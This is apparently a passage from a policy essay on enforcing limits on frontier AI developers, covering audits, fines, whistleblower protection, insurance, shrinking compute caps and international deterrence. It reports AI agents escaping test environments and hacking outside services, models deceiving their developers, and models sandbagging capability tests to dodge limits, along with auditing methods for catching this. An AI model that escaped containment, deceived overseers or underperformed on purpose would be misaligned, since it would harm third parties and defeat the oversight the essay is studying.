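The September commitments have led to access, but none of the resulting arrangements seems to have produced a published assessment by late November. METR's two November reports on Anthropic came from an earlier project. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, says in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that this work was separate from the embedded evaluators.

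Those reports are still the best indication of what such access can achieve. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An outsider could hardly have reached that judgment from public information, and readers can't check it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. McCandlish accepts that the redactions make the work harder to check, but says publishing the details would show other developers how to go faster.

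A government could avoid part of this conflict by having its own examiners read the unredacted evidence under a legal duty of confidentiality. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, but acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect. Bank examiners have legal powers and the bank doesn't choose them, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators and decide what to show them.

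### Records that are harder to falsify

Technical tools could reduce how much an auditor has to take on trust. The simplest is a digital fingerprint, a short code that is calculated from a file and changes if anyone alters the file. A developer could send the regulator a fingerprint of its workload records every day without revealing the records. An auditor who obtained the records a year later could check them against the fingerprints to detect any changes. The technique is old and cheap, but it can't show whether the records were accurate when the fingerprints were taken.

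To check that, an auditor could repeat part of the work. Suppose a developer divides a training run into 10,000 segments and saves the model at the start and end of each. The auditor picks 60 segments at random and recomputes them. If 5 percent of the records are false, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95 percent

The check takes only 0.6 percent of the run's compute. But if 0.1 percent of the records are false, the same sample has only about a 6 percent chance of including one. Researchers have tried related methods on small models, but there seems to be no public example of a government checking a frontier run this way. The auditor would need the training code and a trusted set of chips, and would have to allow for small differences between machines.

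Another tool is attestation, in which a chip uses a secret key, built in by its manufacturer, to sign a statement about the software it is running. Nvidia has sold chips with this feature since the H100, mainly so customers can confirm that nobody has tampered with the system handling their data. Attestation can show that a particular chip is running approved software, but not whether a job is safety research, and it reveals nothing about chips that don't send these statements. Using it to enforce a compute quota would require approved accounting software, which is still at the research stage.

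Network monitoring could distinguish training a model from serving it to customers by how much data the chips exchange. Thousands of chips training one model have to exchange large amounts of data continually, whereas chips serving customers can work in smaller groups and send out mostly text. Devices on the cables between groups could measure this traffic without reading its content. Ordinary network meters exist, but tamper-resistant versions that a foreign government would trust are at best prototypes. Traffic is also a weaker clue for reinforcement learning, because generating attempts at a task needs much less communication than updating the model.

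A fully verifiable data centre would combine these tools. Inspectors would know about every chip, monitor every outside connection, and recompute samples of the work on equipment that all parties trusted. Plan A's shared audits by the United States and China would need something close to this, but nobody has publicly demonstrated it at the scale of a frontier developer. For now, a regulator has to rely on physical inspections and on people who can read the developer's records. Together, these give the following coverage.

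| Kind of limit | What a regulator with access could verify today | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Chips held | Most large holdings, from sales, rental and power records and site visits | Chips missing from every record |
| Size of a training run | The approximate FLOP, from two separate calculations | Which earlier or outside compute to include |
| Shares for training and running | Total chip time and the developer's description of each job | The purpose of generated text and data |
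| Minimum share for outside customers | Most paid use, from invoices and customer checks | Customers whose work feeds back into research |
| Age of models used for research | Completion dates and logged use on systems the auditor can see | Use elsewhere, and what counts as AI R&D |
| Minimum share for safety research | A range, from a sample of projects | Work that also improves capability |
| Ban on penalising the chain of thought | Direct penalties, from training code and reward records | Indirect pressure on the reasoning |
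| Limit on opaque reasoning | Performance without written reasoning, and the design if the developer discloses it | Whether the model did its best on the test |
| Containment standards | Network settings, credentials and the results of stress tests | Weaknesses that the testers missed |
| Ceiling on assessed risk | Whether assessors followed the agreed procedure | Whether their estimate is accurate |

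## Making violations cost more than they earn

A ban on a risky technique deters a developer only if

chance of detection × penalty > gain from breaking the rule

In the threshold example, a developer capped at 25 units of compute gains about €792 million from the risky technique, because it can't win its contract otherwise. Suppose the government bans the technique and has a 10 percent chance of catching a developer that uses it. To deter the developer, the penalty must be more than about €7.9 billion. If the law caps fines at 3 percent of annual turnover and the developer's turnover is €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million. The expected fine is then at most €60 million, about a thirteenth of the gain. A developer that also counts its own expected accident loss of €300 million gains only €492 million, but deterring it would still take a penalty of about €4.9 billion.

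Better detection can't solve this problem alone, because the developer would still profit from the violation even if it were certain to pay the €600 million. The regulator also has to take away more than that.

| What the developer loses if the regulator catches it | Loss (€ million) | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|
| A fine of 3 percent of turnover | 600 | None is high enough |
| The contract payment, because it must withdraw the model first | 1,000 | about 79% |
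| The fine and the contract payment | 1,600 | about 50% |
| One year's profit from a large market | 2,000 | about 40% |
| Four years' profit from that market | 8,000 | about 10% |

The last two rows assume that a quarter of the developer's sales come from the market and that 40 percent of those sales is profit. Exclusion is a powerful penalty, but it also hurts customers. A government whose own ministries rely on the model may not carry out the threat, and the developer will take that into account.

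Taking away a quota works best when the quota is valuable to an honest developer. With the smooth reward, a developer with 25 units earns €750 million a year using the safe technique, and one that ignores accidents gains another €200 million by using the risky one. The threat of losing the quota for a year would deter that developer if the chance of detection were above 27 percent, and a three-year loss would lower that threshold to about 9 percent. In the threshold example, an honest developer earns nothing from its 25 units, so losing them would only take away the chance to cheat again.

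Large penalties also make investigators' mistakes expensive for honest developers. If investigators wrongly find a violation in 2 percent of honest developers, honesty reduces the chance of a penalty by only 8 percentage points, from 10 percent to 2 percent. The penalty then has to be about €9.9 billion to deter violations, which gives each honest developer an expected loss of almost €200 million.

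### Fines and market restrictions in the European Union

The 3 percent in this example matches a limit in the EU's AI Act. According to *Article 101*, part of the European Commission's online edition of the Act, the Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These fines apply to intentional or negligent violations, including giving misleading information or refusing access for an evaluation. The Commission must consider how serious the violation was and how long it lasted, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

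A higher maximum fine, 7 percent of turnover or €35 million, applies to prohibited uses of AI. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) describes the newest of these bans, which took effect on 2 December. For the developer in the example, 7 percent would be €1.4 billion, which would deter it if the chance of detection were above 57 percent. But the risky techniques discussed here aren't among the prohibited uses.

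The Commission's other powers may matter more than its fines. *Article 93* of the Act lets the European Commission ask a developer to restrict sales of a model, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can also ask for measures to reduce a risk if its own evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk in the EU. This last power is as close as the Act comes to controlling which techniques developers use. The Commission could presumably ask for stronger containment or more readable reasoning, but only after examining the model. A developer that ignored the request would again face a fine of up to 3 percent.

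These enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, and the Commission sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. The Commission asked leading developers about security, outside evaluations and how they monitor models after release, and it asked more than 30 companies about copyright and training data.

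In November, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said that the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about agents that escaped from test environments, asking how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in early December, citing unnamed people, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies. No fine under these rules has become public.

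The Commission's chance of detecting violations is hard to estimate, but its own account isn't encouraging. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen told reporters that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press and that companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* points out that OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the Commission but not the earlier attack on RubyGems.

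The institute thinks unclear law may be part of the reason. Developers must report "serious incidents", but legislators wrote the definition for finished AI systems, not for the models inside them. That definition covers serious harm to property, which seems to mean physical objects. The Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches but aren't binding.

It is also unclear how far the Act covers models that a company uses only internally. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was not intended for release, but the incident fell more clearly under the Act because agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, also took part. Bloomberg's sources say the Act has exemptions for research but that the Commission could treat the incidents as failures of risk assessment. A developer that keeps its most hazardous work internal may therefore face less risk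 of a fine than one that sells the resulting model.

The institute suggests protecting developers from sanctions for incidents they report, as aviation regulators do. This gives up some of the penalty in exchange for better detection. That is probably worthwhile for accidents, but a developer that deliberately chose a banned technique shouldn't escape the penalty by reporting the resulting accident.

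### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require large developers to report serious incidents and publish a safety framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation (Morrison Foerster, *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation*, 2025). Illinois can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, has the same maximums as Illinois's.

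Even if a developer were certain to pay a $3 million fine, it would lose less than half a percent of its gain in the threshold example. Legislators had considered much larger fines. Amendments cut SB 53's maximum from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Legislature bill analysis. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, would have allowed fines of up to 10 percent of the cost of a model's training compute for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. For a model that cost $500 million to train, the maximum fines would have been $50 million and $150 million. These are still well below the gain, but they would grow with the size of the project.

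Of the three states, only Illinois requires independent audits, which large developers must have every year from 2028. The law also sets rules on auditors' competence and conflicts of interest (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Audits could make violations much more likely to be detected, but only violations of the duties in the law.

None of the three states bans a risky technique by name. California and Illinois can still affect a developer's choice indirectly, because they can fine it for breaking its own framework. If a developer promises in its framework never to penalise the chain of thought, penalising it becomes a violation. But this also gives developers a reason to promise less, because a careful company that makes a precise promise takes on a legal risk that a competitor with a vague framework avoids.

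| Technique | How EU law could reach it | How state law could reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Penalising the chain of thought | Measures requested after an evaluation | A promise in the developer's framework |
| Opaque reasoning | Measures requested after an evaluation | A promise in the developer's framework |
| Automated AI R&D | The same, but uncertain for models used only internally | The part of the framework on internal use |
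| Weak containment | Duties to assess risks and report serious incidents | The framework, and reports of some incidents |

State reporting rules miss many containment failures. California defines four kinds of "critical safety incident", and the Institute for Law & AI notes that three of them require physical harm to have already happened, so an agent that escaped and hacked another company would often not count. The fourth covers models that deceive their developers, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, which a developer can't judge with confidence. The institute would instead list events that anyone can recognise, such as a model getting around its developer's controls, and require developers to report them whether or not they caused harm. It would also require developers to maintain reasonable detection procedures, so that they couldn't avoid reporting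 incidents by not looking for them.

### Protecting staff who report violations

Employees often know which techniques their company uses, so protecting whistleblowers can be a cheap way to improve detection. Suppose ten people know about a violation and each independently has a 5 percent chance of reporting it. There is then about a 40 percent chance that at least one of them will. With that chance of detection, the penalty needed in the threshold example falls from €7.9 billion to about €2 billion. In practice, colleagues influence each other, so if one is too frightened to report, the others may be too.

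California's SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, and requires large developers to have an internal reporting channel that gives whistleblowers monthly updates. Amendments to the bill removed contractors from this protection, although contractors may well do the testing that reveals a problem. Illinois requires an anonymous channel and quarterly summaries for officers and directors, and lets employees use the attorney general's hotline. Davis Wright Tremaine found no whistleblower provisions in New York's law.

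Legal protection against dismissal doesn't remove the financial reasons to stay silent. In 2024, OpenAI released former employees from agreements not to criticise the company, after it emerged that it had threatened their vested shares in exit documents. The company said it had never cancelled anyone's vested shares and never would. Even without such agreements, employees who report a serious violation may reduce the value of their own stake. A government could offer them a share of the fine as a reward, but 30 percent of a $1 million fine is only $300,000, while the average stake at Anthropic was worth $44 million when the company went public. Larger fines would therefore punish violations more heavily and could fund useful rewards.

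### Liability and compulsory insurance

Liability can deter a developer even if the regulator doesn't know which technique it uses. In the earlier accident example, where the risky technique raises the chance of an accident by 3 percentage points, the developer bears only €300 million of the extra expected loss. If it had to compensate everyone else too, it would bear €3 billion, far more than the gain of €792 million.

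This works only if the developer can pay. The company worth €5 billion in that example would still expect to lose only €150 million, so it would use the technique anyway. It would have to be worth more than about €26 billion to be deterred, because 3 percent of that amount equals the gain. Once damages would bankrupt a company, raising them further doesn't add to its expected loss. Victims must also prove who caused the harm, which is harder if the model left no readable reasoning.

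The law on intrusions by AI agents is unsettled. The Institute for Law & AI thinks prosecutors have a plausible case under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American hacking law, but courts would have to decide what counts as intent when an agent acts on its own. The institute recommends that Congress extend the law to companies that recklessly cause unauthorised access through their agents, which would directly penalise weak containment.

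Compulsory insurance can make a small company pay for a risk larger than its own assets. If the law required the €5 billion company to carry €30 billion of cover, the risky technique would raise the insurer's expected payout by €900 million. An insurer that could see which technique the company used would add at least that much to the premium, and the company would be better off without the technique. The company would also pay the premium in advance, so managers who expected to leave before an accident would still see the cost in this year's accounts.

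If the insurer can't tell which technique a company uses, it has to charge the same premium either way. Insurance then makes the problem worse, because the company no longer risks even its own €5 billion. Insurers would therefore need nearly the same access as an embedded evaluator. They also have no history of AI catastrophes to base premiums on, and if several developers used the same technique, one weakness could lead to many claims at once. Anthropic has told investors that it may be unable to insure against a catastrophe.

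Courts could partly make up for this by charging higher damages for smaller accidents, which developers can afford to pay for. Suppose a technique has a 0.05 percent chance of causing €1 trillion of damage, which nobody could collect from the developer. The expected loss is €500 million. If the technique also has a 5 percent chance of causing a minor accident, adding €10 billion to the damages for that accident would raise the developer's expected costs by the same €500 million. But the €5 billion company couldn't pay that either, and a developer might have no minor accident before the catastrophe. For the worst risks, a government has to rely mainly on restrictions that apply before anything goes wrong.

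### How a weak safety rule can reduce safety

A rule can make products less safe even if every company obeys it. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose AI model and a specialist that adapts it, perhaps for medical use. The developer first raises the AI model's safety to β₀, and the specialist then raises it to β₁. In the paper's simplest example, revenue equals the final safety level β₁, the developer's safety work costs β₀², and the specialist's safety work costs (β₁ − β₀)².

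If the developer and the specialist share revenue equally and there is no regulation, each adds 0.25 to safety, for a final level of 0.5, and each earns 0.1875. If the government requires the specialist's product to reach a safety level of 0.49, the developer can stop working on safety, because the specialist will have to do all of it. The specialist does only what the rule requires, so safety falls from 0.5 to 0.49. The developer's profit rises to 0.245, while the specialist's falls to about 0.005.

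An even weaker rule can reduce safety further. With the same equations and an equal split, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety to that minimum. A requirement of 0.38 would reduce safety by almost a quarter. If the minimum is below 0.375, the developer does better by continuing to invest, so the rule has no effect.

Setting rules for both companies can prevent this. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the specialist must reach 1, final safety doubles and each company's profit rises to 0.25. Without the rule, both would have liked to invest more, but neither could trust the other to do its share. Laufer and colleagues suggest this may help explain why companies sometimes ask for regulation.

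These results depend on customers paying more for safer products, which they may not do when an accident would mostly harm other people. Laufer and colleagues also assume that companies always obey the rule, so their model can't show what happens when a fine is too small. The state laws and the EU's rules for general-purpose models place duties on the original developer, so they are less likely to cause this problem than a rule that applied only to hospitals or banks using its model.

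### Paying inspectors to look for hazards

Inspectors respond to incentives too. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a market in which AI companies must hire private regulators that the government licenses. Each regulator chooses whether to spend 1 unit on good tools and staff. If it does, it has a 60 percent chance of detecting an unsafe company. Otherwise it detects none. Companies see this choice before deciding whether to be safe.

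Paying regulators only when they catch someone discourages good regulation in the cases that matter most, even though it seems efficient for the government. In those cases, companies behave safely when they face a good regulator, so that regulator finds nothing, earns no bounty and loses the 1 unit it invested, while a careless regulator loses nothing. Regulators therefore learn not to invest, and companies go back to being unsafe.

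Bova and colleagues recommend paying every regulator but taking the payment back if it misses an unsafe company. The payment only has to exceed the extra cost of doing the job well, which is 1 here. With a payment of 1.2, a good regulator keeps 0.2 after its costs, while a careless one loses the whole payment when companies take advantage of it. The scheme works less well when companies are unsafe whatever the regulator does. A good regulator then risks missing them and losing its payment, so it may stop investing in doing the job well.

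The government also has to find what the regulators missed, so it still needs its own inspectors. In the model, 50 companies and 50 regulators learn by imitating whoever does best. A market with a few developers and a few evaluators could behave very differently, especially if one developer provided most of an evaluator's income.

The model is still useful for designing audits like those in Illinois. A developer there will hire its own auditor, which may fear losing the client if it reports too much. The state could hold back part of the auditor's fee for several years and cancel that part if investigators found a violation the auditor should have noticed. Paying auditors only for the violations they find would be a mistake, because an auditor that deterred every violation would earn nothing.

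### Promises without penalties

Breaking a voluntary promise carries no fine, so a developer that does so risks mainly its reputation. In July 2023, OpenAI promised to dedicate 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then to aligning superintelligent AI, over four years, and announced a new team for the work, called Superalignment. In May 2024, OpenAI dissolved the team, and Fortune reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received close to that share. OpenAI later told US senators that the promise had always covered safety work across the company, not just one team, and that the company was keeping it.

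Outsiders can't check this, because OpenAI hasn't published how it divided its compute. The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered only 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured at the time. If a company's compute then grows tenfold, that amount is only 2 percent of the new total.

Anthropic's safety policy used to commit the company to pausing development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic could drop this commitment without paying anything, and it did so in a version that took effect in February 2026. Under that version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that if one developer stopped while less careful ones continued, the world could end up less safe. This is a reasonable argument against pausing alone, but it also means the promise was weakest in a close race, when developers are most tempted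 to take risks.

The White House accord of September 2026 has the same weakness. President Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. It may still make a violation more embarrassing, particularly if the promised auditors publish what they find.

Governments can penalize developers for breaking their promises without writing every detail of the rules themselves. If a developer under investigation offers to reduce a systemic risk, the European Commission can make that commitment binding. California and Illinois can fine a developer that breaks its published framework, although California lets developers change their frameworks if they publish their reasons. A government could make such promises harder to abandon by requiring a year's notice before a developer weakens one, or by holding a deposit that the developer would lose by breaking one. If the chance of detection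 were 40 percent, the deposit in the threshold example would have to be about €2 billion.

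## Revising limits as algorithms improve and rivals abroad advance

A fixed cap on training compute loosens every year because developers learn to get more out of each FLOP. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, then after two years a developer can build, under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, a model that would once have taken

10²⁴ × 3² = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP

If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a government would have to cut its cap on training compute threefold each year to hold capability steady. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues leaves training runs below 10²² FLOP unmonitored. A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would fall to that level in just over four years, and any further cuts would apply to runs that the treaty does not monitor.

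Cheaper training also lets more companies reach the limit, so the regulator would have to watch a growing number of developers. In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz give the example of an image classifier that cost over $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021. In their model, the biggest spenders stay ahead because the same improvements let them build more capable systems. A cap removes much of that advantage, since the leaders can't use more compute than a smaller company can afford.

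### How fast a cap loosens

The factor of three comes from Ho and colleagues (2024), who studied pretraining between 2012 and 2023. Other estimates vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a factor of 2 to 6 a year, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says it could be ten or more. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds a factor of roughly 16 to 60 a year for models from 2023 to 2025.

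| Estimate | Yearly factor | What a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP permits after two years, in today's FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report 2026*, low end | 2 | 4 × 10²⁴ |
| Ho and colleagues | about 3 | 9 × 10²⁴ |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026*, high end | 6 | 3.6 × 10²⁵ |
| Epoch AI, the "possibly ten" case | 10 | 10²⁶ |
| MIRI, low end | 16 | 2.6 × 10²⁶ |
| MIRI, high end | 60 | 3.6 × 10²⁷ |

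The estimates differ partly because they count different things. Ho and colleagues looked at pretraining, while MIRI's figure includes everything developers do to a model afterwards, such as reinforcement learning. MIRI's figure also describes matching a capability that someone has already reached, which is probably easier than reaching it first because the follower can copy methods and train on the leader's outputs. Some newer models may also look more efficient than they are because their developers trained them to do well on the benchmarks.

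Studies also differ in whether they hold capability or compute fixed. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) tries both. With compute fixed, as it would be under a cap, capability rose by 0.1 to 1.6 units a year on the paper's own scale, with a median of about 0.4.

Epoch AI also warns that relaxing some assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten. It adds that most of the gain may come from better training data, which a restriction on algorithms wouldn't affect.

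A cap might also slow the algorithmic progress that loosens it, because much of the measured progress may depend on the roughly 4.1-fold yearly growth in compute that Gundlach and colleagues cite.

Several estimates cluster near the bottom of the table. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three between about 3 and 4 a year, including a guess by Dario Amodei. Three is a reasonable planning figure for pretraining, but a regulator who uses it for all progress will probably cut the cap too slowly. If the government cuts its cap ninefold over two years but the true factor is 16 a year, developers could build what once took 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 28 times what the government intended. If the true factor were 2, the same cuts would leave them with less than half the intended capability, measured in compute.

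### Scheduled cuts, expert review and capability triggers

Scheduled cuts are the simplest way to revise a cap, because nobody has to measure anything and developers can plan ahead. But a schedule can't respond to a sudden advance. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, which is equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress.

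A schedule also encourages developers to rush. If the cap falls to a third of its level every January, a developer planning a large run for February will try to finish it in December, perhaps with less testing, much as Danish farmers bought pesticides before the tax rose. Cutting the cap by about 9 percent each month lowers it by the same amount over a year, but a developer that waits a month to fix its containment loses much less. The regulator could instead apply the cap in force when a run starts. Developers would still hurry to begin, but they would have no reason to skip checks at the end.

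An expert body can respond to surprises, and the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would let governments change its thresholds after it takes effect. But developers are the first to know when an algorithm has improved. Suppose a developer finds a method that triples what it gets from its compute. If it tells the experts and they cut the cap to a third, it gains nothing and has still paid for the research, whereas it keeps the whole gain if it stays silent. Developers would therefore publish less and describe their results more modestly, and the experts would lose much of the evidence they need.

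The body could let developers that report a method use it under the old cap for six months, and penalise those that hide one. This gives up a little safety in exchange for better information. The body would still need auditors inside the companies, because a penalty does little to deter developers that don't expect to be caught.

The third approach ties the limit to measured capability. The AI Futures Project suggests using a score such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Under its proposal, auditors would see the results for internal models too, and the government would adjust the limits based on the score instead of guessing how fast algorithms improve.

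A developer's easiest response is to make its model do badly on the tests, which researchers call sandbagging. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this by training the model further on AI research tasks, which may bring out the hidden ability, and by having AI systems search the company's research for signs of sandbagging. A developer could also delay finishing its strongest model until after the test date. Developers are most tempted to do these things if each one's limit depends on its own score, because a good result then reduces only that developer's compute. If the limit depends on the best score in the industry, a good result reduces rivals' compute too, but a careful developer can then lose compute because of somebody else's progress.

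No AI developer seems to have worked under a cap that tightens, so these predictions are based on incentives and on cases such as the pesticide tax. A sensible arrangement would combine the approaches by cutting the cap slightly and automatically each month, while letting an expert body speed up or suspend the cuts after independent tests. If the experts couldn't agree, the scheduled cuts would continue, so a developer would gain nothing by prolonging the argument.

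### If only one country slows down

A government that tightens its limits also has to consider developers it can't regulate. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China by about four to eight months, but that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted. It reasons that much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered, so China would have less to copy if the Americans stopped. The United States could use the year to reduce risk, then speed up again if China were about to overtake it.

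Scher and colleagues are more pessimistic. They think the nearest Chinese company might catch up around six months into an American pause, and they warn that if only cautious actors stop, the others will carry on. Even an agreement between the United States and China would, in their view, last only a couple of years unless somebody enforced it on the rest of the world.

Much of this disagreement is about how much the follower's progress depends on the leader's. Suppose the United States is six months ahead and slows to half speed. If China continues at full speed, it catches up in one year. If half of China's progress depends on American progress, China slows to three quarters of its former speed and catches up in two years.

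In an interview with 80,000 Hours recorded in July 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo takes the dependence argument furthest, saying that the most effective way to slow Chinese AI may be to slow American AI. He suggests requiring companies to use 80 percent of their compute for customers, which he guesses would slow progress by 25 to 50 percent, but he calls these ideas tentative. He also assumes that Chinese intelligence services have deeply penetrated the American companies. If so, racing ahead would mostly give China better models to steal. The AI Futures Project adds that slowing down while rushing to improve security could leave the United States with a larger lead later.

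The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* expresses more doubt that China will stay behind. It estimates the American lead at perhaps eight months but notes that China produces more electricity, more industrial robots and more of many other things that a long competition would require.

None of these estimates shows that the developers who would take over the lead are less careful, but a change of leader could matter even if they were equally careful. In Heim and Pilz's account, the developer with the most compute usually finds a dangerous capability first, and a government can use the time before others reproduce it to prepare defences. If a domestic cap is too strict for too long, a foreign company with no duty to warn that government could find the capability first.

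### What chip export controls show

American export controls are the main existing attempt to keep AI compute from a rival, but they have had several weaknesses. Kokotajlo considers chip smuggling serious enough that he would either enforce the controls properly or repeal them. Controls on hardware also don't stop know-how from crossing borders, as DeepSeek's use of published research showed. Tom Davidson of Forethought writes that Nvidia successfully lobbied the US government to remove export controls on its chips.

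Kokotajlo and Davidson suggest that a limit can weaken even if nobody breaks it, because the companies it hurts persuade the government to change it. They don't say how many chips have been smuggled or newly permitted, so a regulator can't use their remarks to estimate how much compute has leaked.

Smuggling could also make a later agreement harder to reach. Kokotajlo worries that the Chinese government may not know where the smuggled chips are. It could then sincerely want a deal but be unable to prove that it had no secret project.

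According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project expects the two governments to find 98.5 percent of existing chips under Plan A. The group calculates that a secret project with the other 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. Better algorithms would gradually shorten that time, so even a well-enforced agreement couldn't safely keep the same rules forever.

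### The danger when a limit ends

A limit on how developers use compute lets them keep their chips. Suppose a developer has 100 units of compute and the rules allow 5 for capability research. If the rules end overnight, it can use all 100 for that research, a twentyfold increase, without buying any more chips. The AI Futures Project and Davidson estimate that ten times the compute makes an intelligence explosion five or six times faster. By those estimates, the developer's research would run about eight to ten times as fast as the day before.

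The jump grows as data centres expand, so Davidson fears that the collapse of Plan A could compress a year of progress into days. He adds that banned algorithms would accumulate, and a government that broke the deal could start using them all at once. By then, more companies and countries would also have enough compute to attempt such a jump. The danger wouldn't increase in proportion to the speed, though, because researchers would have had years to work on safety.

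A government that ends a domestic limit deliberately can avoid the jump by raising the share for capability research in steps, for example from 5 percent to 10 and then 20, and testing at each stage. This doesn't help if an international agreement collapses, because nobody would be left to enforce the steps. The AI Futures Project thinks the problem matters less for domestic limits, which it expects to last only a year or so.

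### Plan A's threat to destroy new data centres

Plan A proposes "mutually assured compute destruction". If the deal collapses, each side can destroy the data centres the other has built since signing, so that both return to roughly the compute they started with. Kokotajlo would combine two methods. The new chips would stop working unless they regularly received a coded message from the rival country. The United States would also build its new data centres in a country such as Mongolia, and China in one such as Canada, where the rival could seize or destroy them without attacking American or Chinese territory.

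Davidson doubts that this would work. A country that cheated might finish before its rival noticed, or copy its best models elsewhere before the attack. It might also have secretly disabled the shutdown mechanism or sent troops to defend the buildings.

Davidson mainly worries that the rival wouldn't carry out its threat to retaliate. Nuclear deterrence works because fear of retaliation stops each side from striking. Here, the same fear would stop a country from punishing a cheat. If China destroyed America's new data centres, it would lose its own, and Davidson thinks both sides would also have to destroy chip factories and robots to prevent rapid rebuilding. China would also end up relatively weaker. In the scenario for 2040, it has 20 percent of the world's compute and the United States has 35 percent, but China has only 8 percent of the older compute that would survive, compared with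 80 percent for the United States.

As a possible remedy, Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems destroy the data centres without human approval. That would make the threat more believable but remove the last chance for a person to stop an attack based on a false alarm.

Kokotajlo accepts that the economic damage would be huge and considers this useful, because governments shouldn't be able to threaten each other's compute over a tariff. They would use the threat only against something they feared more than the damage. If a rival thought a project was probably safe, it might let the project continue and be wrong. He still prefers that to the present race, because everyone would have had years to examine the safety case. His argument is persuasive about extreme violations, but much less so about uncertain cases, which are likely to be more common.

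Those cases need a procedure for settling disputes, which critics say Plan A lacks. In the scenario's dispute over AI that keeps learning after release, the two presidents bargain and threaten until one gives way. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* contrasts this with the World Trade Organization, whose procedure is meant to settle disputes by something other than strength. It doubts that a government would put its economy at a rival's mercy without such a procedure. It also points out that experts may never agree that a training run has become dangerous, whereas radar can detect a missile launch.

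A member of the AI Futures Project replied that the group would gladly adopt a better structure if somebody proposed one. According to the critique, this is hard because there are only two main parties, and neither will accept a procedure that lets the other outvote it. But the agreement could at least specify what happens when they disagree. If a technique were legal until both governments banned it, either could protect its own companies by refusing to ban it. If it were forbidden until both approved it, either could block a technique that worried it, but could also block a harmless one to hold its rival back. Astral Codex Ten describes a rule of the second kind for overall capability, under which the two countries raise a ceiling together. Applying the same rule to new techniques would slow useful research, but a government that objected to a technique wouldn't have to choose between giving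 way and destroying data centres.
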